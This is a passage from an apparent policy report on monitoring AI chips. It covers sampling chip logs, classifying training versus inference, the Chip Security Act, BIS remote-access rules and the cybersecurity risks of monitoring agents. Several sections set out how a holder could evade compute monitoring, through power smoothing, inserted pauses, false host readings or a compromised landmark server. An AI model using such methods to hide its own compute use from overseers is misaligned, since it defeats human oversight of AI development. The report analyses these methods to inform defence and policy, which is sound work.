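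An inspector would then take the logs from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each digest. If a digest matched a declared run, the inspector could repeat short stretches of the training from the developer's records to check that this training produced those weights. A digest that matched no declared run would mean the chip had worked on something undeclared. Shavit also wanted to track the supply of chips, because otherwise a developer could do the forbidden training on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

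Random sampling makes large secret runs hard to hide. If a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, and each of those 1,000 saved at least one digest, an inspector who checked 30 chips at random would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one chip from the secret run. If the run used only 100 chips, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips for a 95 percent chance. Sampling therefore works best on the runs that most concern governments, because those runs need the most chips.

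The scheme requires far more of a developer than telemetry does. An inspector has to see the developer's training data and code, or at least run a check on them in a place both sides trust, and Fleet Intelligence collects nothing comparable. Repeating a calculation on different hardware can also give slightly different results because of rounding, so the inspector must decide how large a difference is acceptable, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that margin.

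### Telling training from running a model

A less intrusive approach is to infer the type of work from its pattern. In training, thousands of GPUs typically process a batch of data together, exchange their results and start on the next batch. They can repeat this for weeks, with heavy traffic inside the cluster and relatively little to the outside. GPUs that run a finished model for users work in smaller groups, and their load rises and falls with demand. They also use more of their arithmetic capacity when processing a user's question than when generating the answer, because they spend more of the time fetching data from memory during generation.

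Training can change a data centre's power use enough to be visible from outside the building. Meta's engineers reported that when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed at the same moment, power use could swing by tens of megawatts. But the cycle of computing and exchanging results often takes only seconds, so an agent that reads the power once a minute would miss most of this pattern. Fleet Intelligence could be set to read every second, producing 60 times as many readings. Even at its default setting, it would show whether thousands of GPUs had been busy continuously for a month.

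Traffic between GPUs can reveal which program they are running. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang and colleagues studied NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs in the same system. They tried to identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs was running, using only the traffic on this connection and the delays it caused. Their best F1 score, a measure that counts both missed and mistaken identifications, was about 98 percent. A monitor with access to the same traffic counters might do as well with familiar programs. However, a classifier that knows only those 18 programs cannot correctly identify any other, and the study tested ordinary programs, not those of a holder who expected to be watched.

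When forbidden training runs are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag many more innocent jobs than forbidden ones. If ten out of 10,000 jobs were forbidden training runs, a classifier that was right 98 percent of the time would flag about 200 innocent jobs along with about ten forbidden ones.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, the 2026 paper whose fingerprint identified a GPU's model, also tests a method that doesn't rely on the host's readings. The monitor gives the GPU a task and measures how long it takes. If another job is already using the GPU, the task takes longer or can't get the memory it needs. The monitor can therefore detect that a supposedly idle GPU is busy, but it learns little about the other job.

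### How a holder could disguise the pattern

Large power swings can damage equipment and disturb the electricity grid, so data centres want to smooth them. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) discusses running extra work on GPUs during quiet moments, using GPU features that hold the power steady, and installing batteries. Any of these would also hide the power pattern that a monitor hoped to see. A smooth power curve is therefore no sign that an operator is hiding a training run, and an operator that was hiding one could plausibly say it was protecting its equipment or the grid.

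A holder could also slow the training down or insert pauses at random to imitate changing demand from users. If the GPUs were idle for an extra 30 percent of the time, a 90-day run would take about 129 days, or the holder would need about 43 percent more GPUs to finish on schedule. The delay or expense might deter a company racing its competitors, but not necessarily a government with a secret programme. If the monitor relied on readings from the host, the holder could avoid both by sending false readings.

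The distinction between training a model and running one is also becoming less clear. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The GPUs that generate those answers behave much like GPUs serving customers. A cluster could therefore appear to a monitor to be mostly running a model when all of its work was part of training one.

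Classification is thus most useful for checking whether an operator's declaration is honest. If an operator says that a cluster serves a chatbot, but its GPUs show constant load for six weeks and almost no external network traffic, an investigator has good reason to ask for the training records. A pattern that fits the declaration is much weaker evidence, because the operator knew which pattern to produce.

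### The content of the work

Fleet Intelligence's readings don't include a customer's questions, training data or model weights. A GPU used to design a weapon could produce nearly the same graphs of power, temperature and utilization as one used to design a medicine.

Network traffic can reveal more than operators expect, even when it is encrypted. Encryption hides the words of a chatbot conversation but not the size and timing of the packets, which can hint at the topic because many chatbots send their answers a few words at a time. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained classifiers to recognise conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering, from this encrypted traffic, and tested them on 28 language models. In a scenario where only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic, the classifier could find 5 to 20 percent of those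 conversations with no false alarms for many of the models.

This demonstrated an attack that chatbot companies have good reason to prevent. McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending words in larger groups and inserting extra packets. Each defence made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. The method also needs a stream of answers to watch, so it would reveal nothing about a training run that sends no answers. A regulator that used it would be spying on ordinary users' conversations to learn about a few.

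For export controls, who the customer is often matters more than what the job is about. The Chinese developers whom Senator Scott complained about may rent chips for jobs that look the same as a local company's. The evidence that would identify them is in the cloud companies' contracts, payment records and login histories, which a GPU's sensors can't detect.

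## What US rules and bills require

In early December 2026, no general US rule required location verification for exported AI chips. Congress was close to passing a bill that would, the Chip Security Act. BIS had just begun to require licences for large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia had announced that some foreign customers would have to report where their chips were.

### The bill as introduced

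Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced AI hardware. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification on every such product before its export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

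Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that it had reached a different user, or that someone had tampered with it. Like some other export duties, this one depends on what a company knows, so a company that rarely checked its chips would have little to report. Commerce could also keep a registry of every covered chip, with its location and current user.

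The bill also called for a study, within a year, of stronger measures, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. Commerce would have to require any measures it judged appropriate within two years of completing the study.

### What the committee changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The vote was probably 42–0. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives that count, and The Lobby News' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*, lists it in the standard wording for a recorded vote. However, Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. The official record, the Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings*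 (2026), confirms that the committee ordered the bill reported as amended but gives no count.

The main change was to widen the methods that exporters could use. The introduced bill had required location verification for every chip. Under the approved version, BIS would require security mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress. The broader approach dates back at least to July 2025, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed audits, company certifications and timed checks as alternatives.

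Huizenga offered a revised text on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It may differ in detail from the version the committee approved in March, but it also allows several methods.

| | Introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Advanced AI chips and computers | The same, but only those designed or marketed for data centres |
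| Main duty | Verify location | Verify whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger measures later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible on competitiveness and security grounds |

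If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the original deadline would fall on 29 June 2027. Under the June text, Commerce would have until 29 July to send Congress its recommendations, until 27 September to propose regulations and until the end of 2027 to finish them.

Under the June text, Commerce also no longer has to study workload verification or changes to a smuggled chip's functions. The text exempts gaming cards, ordinary CPUs and network switches.

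### Audits, statements or timed replies

The June text lists three acceptable methods: periodic audits at the approved site, periodic attestations, and timed checks by a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that all its chips are accounted for, not the cryptographic proof that a GPU produces. Commerce could accept such statements from US companies, their subsidiaries or others it considers reliable, but only if the US company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

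A statement from a large American cloud company that owns and runs a data centre in Johor may be good evidence, because the company has a lot to lose by lying and its records may be more reliable than a timed reply over a badly routed connection. The same statement from a little-known reseller would be much weaker evidence. Replicas like those in the Supermicro case could fool an audit unless the auditor checked the chips cryptographically.

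Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could demand timed replies from new buyers in Malaysia but accept statements from established American firms. The law's effect on smuggling would depend heavily on how Commerce used this discretion.

The new wording of the main duty helps timing-based location checks, because a monitor would only have to rule out destinations of concern, as the 3-millisecond reply does in the Johor example. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce names.

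### When a check fails

Under the June text, Commerce could require companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted. The bill as introduced required a report only when a licence holder had credible information that something was wrong.

The difference could be large. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, the new trigger would produce 1,890 reports, more than half of them about chips that are where they are supposed to be. However, the text requires Commerce to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A one-week grace period would remove most reports with temporary causes, but not those caused by permanently indirect network routes.

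### What the law could not be read to require

Under the June text, the law would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that stops a chip working outside a permitted area), location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The law would not apply to chips in the United States, or to companies that only manufacture chips that others have designed.

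These limits are weaker than prohibitions. Under them, this law would not order Commerce to demand a kill switch, but another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A foreign buyer who feared Washington might one day disable its chips would want an explicit ban.

Because of the hardware limit, the first checks would probably rely on software or firmware. These would be quicker to introduce, but they would not give H100s the better attestation of Blackwell chips. The duty applies to exports, reexports and transfers, so it would not cover most chips already abroad, such as a GPU that stayed with the same user in Malaysia.

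### Where the bill stands

Congress passes a defence authorization bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate's version had stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated new drafts in November that included parts of the Chip Security Act.

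The bill then cleared its last known obstacle in the negotiations. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence package, after House and Senate leaders had approved the plan. She cited unnamed people familiar with the talks. Congressional leaders had not yet released the package, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign.

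The bill looked likely to pass, but its final wording was uncertain. Eastland's sources said it had changed little, and she described the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Audits therefore probably remained an alternative to timed replies. If negotiators dropped the measure, the bill would lapse when the current Congress ended in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

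### What already applies

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it does not require companies to do anything. Huizenga says his bill supports the plan, The Ripon Advance reported.

BIS can attach conditions to individual licences, and a condition could require location checks. Licences are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how common such conditions are. The conditions bind only the companies that receive those licences.

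Existing rules focus more on the recipient. According to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), BIS explained in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the company is located elsewhere. A GPU could be in the Malaysian data centre named on its shipping papers and still be there illegally because of who owns the data centre.

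BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy for some chips bound for China. By May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. If such chips did reach China, timing a chip's reply could not show whether it was with an approved buyer in Shenzhen or a barred one nearby.

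### The right location and the wrong customer

A company can use a chip without owning or importing it. Suppose a data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s and rents half of them to an AI developer in Shenzhen. The developer sends its programs and data and receives the results over the internet. A location check would find nothing wrong, because the GPUs stay in Johor, the landmark in Singapore gets its replies in 3 milliseconds, and the serial numbers match the export papers.

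BIS addressed such rentals in an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. The rule takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid limits on physical shipments.

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that gives a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). This is the main threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard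 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a figure of 750.

The rental of 1,000 H100s in Johor comes to 15.8 million TPP and would need a licence. A rental of 500, at 7.9 million TPP, would not need one under this provision. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the limit. But a developer could rent 500 GPUs from each of three unconnected companies and have 1,500 in total, while each supplier saw only a rental below the threshold.

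A data centre that starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company must also get a licence, even if it installed the chips years ago. Companies that were already doing so have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The limits also apply to companies that use the chips to train models for Chinese firms, but not to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

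Enforcement relies on customer checks. Exporters must ask foreign data centres whether their customers belong to companies from restricted countries. If a data centre won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The presumption gives exporters a reason to ask, but a shell company with well-hidden owners could still pass the check.

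The rule also helps counter physical smuggling. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-headquartered recipients that report every month. This will give BIS more declared buyers and quantities to compare with later location checks. On 23 November Commerce also added Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the unexplained shortfall of chips, to its Entity List of organisations subject to special export restrictions.

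BIS's legal authority to regulate rentals is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a separate bill to give it this authority, and a company challenging the rule could cite both facts. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders have agreed to put in the same defence package, includes limits on remote access and might settle the matter.

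### Nvidia's condition of sale

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. IANS does not limit the requirement to particular non-US neoclouds, but CBS News says it applies to some of them. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, which could reveal that a shipment never arrived. Neither outlet mentions a penalty for refusing.

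This requirement is Nvidia's condition for doing business, not a law. Nvidia can refuse further orders or withdraw support where its contracts allow, but it can't impose fines or bring criminal charges. It can also relax the requirement at any time. The requirement doesn't cover chips from competitors such as AMD, and it may not cover buyers that aren't neoclouds.

A breach of the Chip Security Act would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which wilful offenders can face up to 20 years in prison. A neocloud that deliberately gave BIS a false location could break export law even if it had installed the software only to satisfy Nvidia.

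Fleet Intelligence would not clearly satisfy the Chip Security Act either. Its public documents describe operators entering locations themselves, which is not a timed check. Commerce would have to decide whether the service, perhaps combined with Nvidia's site visits, provided enough confidence that chips had not gone to China.

### Costs, competitors and the promise of more exports

Industry's objections concern cost and lost sales as well as feasibility. On cost, CBO expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It expects the bill's direct mandates on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which such mandates get special attention in Congress.

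But CBO leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms. Exporters have no right to a licence, so under federal budget rules the conditions for getting one do not count as mandates. The $214 million comparison covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a licence, so we can learn little from it about the cost of running location checks.

Even at the earlier high estimate of $12.5 million a year, landmark servers for 100,000 chips would cost $125 per chip annually. Lost sales could cost far more. If a foreign buyer cancelled an order for 1,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, the seller would lose $30 million in revenue. A buyer might cancel because it disliked being monitored, feared delays or could get an adequate chip from a supplier in another country. Nobody appears to have measured how many buyers would do this.

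The June text offers chipmakers some protection. Commerce would assess foreign competitors' chips every year and could waive the requirements, but only if the Secretary found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security interests, and that other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

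Supporters reply that verification could increase exports. The bill as introduced states the hope that better detection of smuggling will allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exports require confidence that the chips won't reach the Chinese military.

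This is plausible for a buyer in Malaysia who might otherwise be refused a licence. BIS would take less risk in approving the order if it could check the buyer's chips every day. But neither version of the bill obliges BIS to approve more exports. Under the June text, Commerce would only recommend any changes that would allow more flexibility. CBO, by contrast, predicts that the bill would increase the number of licences BIS denies. The supporters' case therefore depends on whether BIS rewards buyers who accept verification.

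### Requirements in other countries

No other government appears to require AI chips to prove their location. Malaysia has come closest. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

Operators would make these disclosures themselves, but officials could check them against each other. An operator that had imported 10,000 H100s but used only enough electricity for 1,000 would have to explain where the rest were, or why they were switched off. Malaysian officials could also compare the import figures with the quantities on US export licences, if the two governments shared their records.

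## How required connections expose data centres to attack

A data centre that reports on its chips must run extra software that exchanges messages with an outside server. The software and the connection both enlarge the data centre's attack surface, the points where an attacker can try to enter a system or extract data. Supporters of location checks think the increase is tiny. Burga, of the Institute for Progress, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface". He thought, however, that a system that could shut chips down remotely might create new vulnerabilities.

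He is nearly right about the simplest check, in which a chip signs a random number and a landmark server times the reply. But companies may try to satisfy the same rule with much larger systems, such as Fleet Intelligence, which puts a program with wide access on every server, needs regular software updates, and collects its results in one central service. An attacker could exploit each of these parts in a different way.

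### The agent on the server

Under Nvidia's instructions, users start the Fleet Intelligence agent with sudo, a command that runs a program with administrator rights. According to Nvidia's *Architecture*, the agent runs either directly on the host server or in a container, an isolated package of software. Even in a container, it can see the parts of the host that it needs to monitor. Such access is normal for monitoring software. The agent described in IBM's *Host agent security considerations* also runs with special privileges and needs write access to the host.

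Nvidia calls its agent read-only, but the agent has administrator rights that would allow it to do more than its code is written to do. An attacker who managed to run code inside the agent could gain those rights. On an ordinary server, that might be enough to copy model weights, read customers' data or stop their jobs. Confidential computing would hide some of the data from the host, but it wouldn't prevent an attacker from stopping jobs.

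The agent's default settings make such an attack difficult because it answers requests only through a local connection point that only the server's administrator can open. An operator can instead open a network port so that other monitoring tools can fetch the readings, and Nvidia's sample configuration for containers opens that port on all of the agent's network addresses. The agent then replies over unencrypted HTTP, and the sample requests in Nvidia's usage guide include no password. Anyone who could reach the port could probably learn how busy the machine was and what was wrong with it.

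Requests to the agent can also name the component whose readings the sender wants. If a program puts such text into a database query without handling it safely, a sender can insert their own database commands, an attack known as SQL injection. The agent keeps its readings in a local database, for 24 hours by default, and also stores the token that identifies the server to Nvidia's cloud. An injection flaw could therefore expose a day of readings and possibly the token, which an attacker could use to send false reports in the server's name. It wouldn't expose the GPU's device key, so the attacker still couldn't forge a signed reply from the chip.

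With the default settings, only someone with administrator rights could send the request, so a flaw of this kind would matter most on servers with an open port. Nvidia tightened this part of the system in version 1.2, whose release notes list stricter file permissions, several fixes to the checks on encrypted connections, and a block on reaching a containerised agent from outside. The notes don't rate the severity of the problems or mention any attacks.

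More serious flaws have turned up in the GPU software around the agent. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists CVE-2025-23359, a flaw in both Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets containers use GPUs, and its GPU Operator, which manages GPU software across many servers. The flaw, which Nvidia rated 8.3 out of 10 for severity, could let a malicious container reach the host's files. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed another container escape flaw in the toolkit, rated 9.0, that an attacker could exploit with a three-line container file.

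These flaws matter most to clouds that run several customers' containers on one server, because one customer could attack the others. An attacker might also use such flaws to reach the agent from the customer's side instead of over the internet. The container version of the agent requires the GPU Operator, according to Nvidia's *Helm Installation*. But many clouds run the GPU Operator anyway, and a location check could work without it. The two cases are therefore evidence about GPU software in general, and provide little evidence about the added risk of checking a chip's location.

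### The opening in the firewall

Fleet Intelligence needs the firewall to allow encrypted web traffic from the server to a named Nvidia address, according to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting*. The server opens the connection, so the operator doesn't have to allow incoming connections from the internet. An attacker without access to a system inside the data centre would gain little from this rule.

An intruder who was already inside could gain more, since the rule creates a way out for stolen data. How useful the rule is to the intruder depends on how narrowly the operator writes it. A rule that allows traffic to one Nvidia service is hard to exploit without also breaking into that service, but if the rule covers every address of a large cloud company, the intruder can send data to a server they rent there. The container version of the agent has a similar problem, because the servers download it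 from GitHub's public registry, where anyone with an account can publish. An operator can avoid this by keeping its own copy of the software, which Nvidia's installation settings allow.

Timing schemes can require a different opening in the firewall. In the later *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposal, several landmarks ping the chip's server, so the firewall must let in messages from each of them. A ping only triggers an echo and doesn't let the sender log in, but the echo confirms that a server exists at that address. A program that accepts more complicated messages from outside could also have exploitable flaws.

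A signed location check doesn't need inbound connections, though. The chip's server could open a connection to each landmark, which would then send its random number over that connection and time the signed reply. The distance bound would be the same, because it depends only on the time between the landmark sending the number and receiving the signature.

### The management controller

Most data-centre servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff administer the server remotely, even when its main operating system has crashed. Nvidia's *BMC and Out of Band Setup*, written for another of its products, requires a controller that can switch the server on and off, change which device it starts from, disable Secure Boot (a check on the software that loads at startup), install firmware and open a console. An attacker who controls the management controller can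 therefore do nearly everything that a person standing at the machine could.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management-controller software that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach the controller's web interface could bypass its login and then take over the server, install malicious firmware or make the machine restart endlessly. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on several servers, including an HPE model built to hold eight H100s. In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using.

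Another company, Binarly, reported in September 2025 that specially made firmware could pass the signature checks on some Supermicro management controllers. An attacker first needed administrator access to the controller, so the flaw was harder to exploit than the AMI flaw. But malicious firmware on the controller can survive even if the server's operating system is completely reinstalled.

Neither case involved location monitoring, but both are a reason to leave the management controller out of it, because a GPU can send a timed reply without using the controller. Nvidia may already collect some data through management controllers, since the release notes for Fleet Intelligence mention an "out-of-band collector" and a hostname for each server's controller. Operators can limit the danger by keeping management controllers on a separate network and sending readings out through a relay. A regulation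 that led operators to connect these controllers directly to an outside service would make their servers much less secure.

### Software updates

If an attacker can alter an update, data centres will install the attacker's code themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to find a flaw on each server. The code will run with whatever rights the agent has.

In the best-known example, hackers broke into SolarWinds, an American software company, in September 2019. The US government later linked them to Russian foreign intelligence. In 2020 the hackers planted code in updates to Orion, the company's network-monitoring program, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the updates as usual. The company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed them. US officials said the hackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

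Like a GPU monitoring agent, SolarWinds' Orion software had wide access to the machines it watched, and customers trusted its maker. The hackers inserted their code before SolarWinds signed the updates, so the signatures didn't help. The same can happen to any widely installed monitoring program, though most SolarWinds customers who received the bad update suffered no further intrusion. The hackers couldn't give any commands until the infected machines contacted them over the internet, and a firewall that allowed traffic only to a short list of addresses could have prevented that contact.

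Under Nvidia's installation guide for Fleet Intelligence, operators download and install each new version themselves. They can test an update on a few servers first, but operators who are slow to install it leave old flaws in place for longer. AI models are getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so operators have less time to install a fix before someone attacks an exposed system.

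### Landmark servers

A landmark server needs no administrator rights on the machines it times and holds no customer data. An attacker who broke into one would mostly be able to falsify location records. The attacker couldn't forge a chip's signature, but could report that a reply took 3 milliseconds when it took 30, making a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor. The attacker could also report slow replies from chips that are where their owners say they are, prompting investigators to pursue them.

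Other landmarks might not expose the lie. A slow reply never proves that a chip is far away, so a smuggler could delay the replies to honest landmarks until their circles covered both cities. It would help to require fast replies to at least two separately controlled landmarks before clearing a chip, or to ignore a share of the tightest limits, as Sheng and colleagues' method does. Both measures need more landmarks near the chip than a minimal system would have.

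In some designs, the chip works out its own location from its distance to trusted servers. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that someone with a private data centre could imitate those servers, and the chip would measure a short distance to the imitations. He proposes having the chip verify cryptographically that each reply comes from the real server. An imitation can't deceive the monitor in this way when the landmark does the timing. The chip's server should still authenticate the landmark, because otherwise anyone could make the server answer challenges and perhaps overload it.

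An attacker who compromised a landmark would also learn the network addresses of the servers it checks. Those addresses would help in planning an attack, but an attacker could learn far more from the central database.

### The central database

A central service has to accept data from every machine it monitors, including machines that belong to smugglers, who could use that data to attack the service if its software is flawed. Fleet, an open-source program for managing a company's computers that is unrelated to Fleet Intelligence, had such a flaw. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54245* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, an attacker who controlled a single enrolled computer could read or change any data in Fleet's central database. Fleet took a value reported by that computer and later put it into a database query without proper safeguards. The flaw affected an optional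 feature of the paid version, and OSV rates its severity 7.6 out of 10.

A comparable flaw in a chip registry would be especially damaging, because a smuggler could legitimately enrol one GPU and use its reports to break in. The smuggler might then delete the record of a missed check, change the recorded location of a missing shipment or copy competitors' records. The Fleet case shows that a central service should treat every report as potentially hostile, even one from a properly enrolled machine with a valid token. It does not suggest that Nvidia's service has such a flaw.

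Attackers could also use less technical methods, such as stealing a key. Since version 1.6 of Fleet Intelligence, an operator's software has been able to use a key to retrieve all of the operator's data through a public interface. Someone who stole that key could probably do the same. Nvidia lets customers limit what each key can do, and it has added a firewall for web requests and a limit on how many requests each client can send. These measures should reduce the damage from one stolen key, but they would help less if an attacker took over the service itself.

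A registry at BIS would hold a second copy of some of the same information. The government would be responsible for protecting that copy, and a chipmaker's good security would not help if it leaked.

### What stolen records would reveal

Fleet Intelligence doesn't collect model weights or customers' questions, so a thief couldn't use its database to copy a model. The records would still show where an operator's sites are, how many GPUs each one holds, how heavily they are used and when they fail.

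If the records showed 16,000 GPUs at one site running almost continuously for ten weeks and then going idle, a competitor might guess that a large training run had just ended and that a new model was on the way. A customer could use a record of outages to learn which cloud is unreliable, and a saboteur could use it to find the site that takes longest to recover. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists leaks of companies' confidential information among the unsolved problems in designing monitoring systems.

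The software information may be the most useful to an attacker. According to Nvidia's inventory guide, the service shows each machine's agent, GPU driver and operating system versions, along with current security alerts. It compares machines with Nvidia's list of known flaws so that operators can see what needs fixing. If 150 of an operator's 2,000 servers had an old driver with a serious flaw, someone who stole this information would have a list of those 150 without scanning the network.

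How much it matters if a connection reveals a data centre's location or activity depends on who owns the chips. Commercial cloud companies often advertise the cities they operate in and may announce the size of their largest clusters. A defence ministry may keep the existence of a site secret, and a change in the site's activity could hint at an operation. A location rule could leave out software versions and utilization figures, because neither is needed to establish that a chip is outside China.

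### How much risk a connection adds

The extra risk from monitoring is the difference between a site's risk with and without the monitoring connection. A list of past hacks doesn't measure that difference, because many of the victims would have been exposed anyway.

The choice of measure affects the result. For example, suppose that each outside connection has an independent 0.5 percent chance, an invented figure, of leading to a serious breach each year.

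| Site | Existing connections | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | 40 | 18.2% | 18.6% |
| Private cluster | 2 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Air-gapped government site | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

The new connection adds nearly the same absolute risk in every case, between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points, although this increase is a fortieth of the cloud's previous risk and half of the private cluster's. A cloud's many existing connections are therefore not enough to show that another one is harmless.

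A better reason to think the cloud faces less extra risk is that the connections overlap. A commercial cloud already installs Nvidia's drivers and probably other Nvidia management software. If hackers corrupted Nvidia's software build system, they could reach the cloud through a driver update whether or not it ran the monitoring agent. Suppose this shared risk accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 percentage points. The agent would add only about 0.2 points at the cloud, from its own flaws and its central service. The cloud also has security staff who install fixes regularly. In August 2026, for example, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) covered vulnerabilities in several Nvidia products, including Unified Fabric Manager, which manages the networks between servers. A cloud that uses this software has to respond to such notices regardless of export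 controls.

A private cluster is harder to judge. A bank or an AI developer might keep valuable model weights on the machines and allow only two outside links, both closely watched. Adding a link that carries only signed replies could still be acceptable. A full agent with administrator rights on every server would be a larger concession, especially if the company currently downloads Nvidia's software by hand and checks it before installing it.

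An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks, and its security plan may depend on that. Staff may leave some flaws unpatched because nobody outside can reach them, and even a narrow new link could make those flaws exploitable. The link could also let a corrupted driver update receive commands from outside. The 0.5 percent in the example would therefore be too low for such a site, and a breach there could do far more damage. Requiring an air-gapped site to connect to the internet would probably harm security more than it was worth, so such sites need offline checks instead.

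The example also treats each site separately, but a breach of a shared monitoring service could affect every site that uses it on the same day, rather than just one company and its customers. Even if such a breach is unlikely, it could do much more damage if most of the world's data centres were required to use the same service.

These comparisons are also relevant to the clause in the Chip Security Act's June text about mechanisms that undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The same connection could undermine security at an air-gapped site but make little difference at a commercial cloud, so Commerce would be better able to judge its effect by considering each kind of site separately.

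### Reports and commands

A breach of a monitoring service is much more dangerous if the service can give commands. If the service only receives reports, an attacker who takes it over can steal or falsify records and perhaps try to exploit flaws in the agents that contact it. If the agents accept instructions to change settings, install software or restart machines, the attacker can send those instructions to every connected server without finding another flaw.

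Nvidia's agent builds on an open-source program called GPUd, according to Nvidia (2026). The documentation for one version of GPUd on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for software written in Go, describes a request format with fields for a new software version and new settings. Another page describes a function that restarts the machine, with an optional delay so that a remote server can receive a reply first. Nvidia describes its agent as read-only, which suggests that it doesn't accept such commands, and nothing in these pages shows otherwise. But software often inherits functions that its new maker doesn't need, and removing them is safer than leaving them unused.

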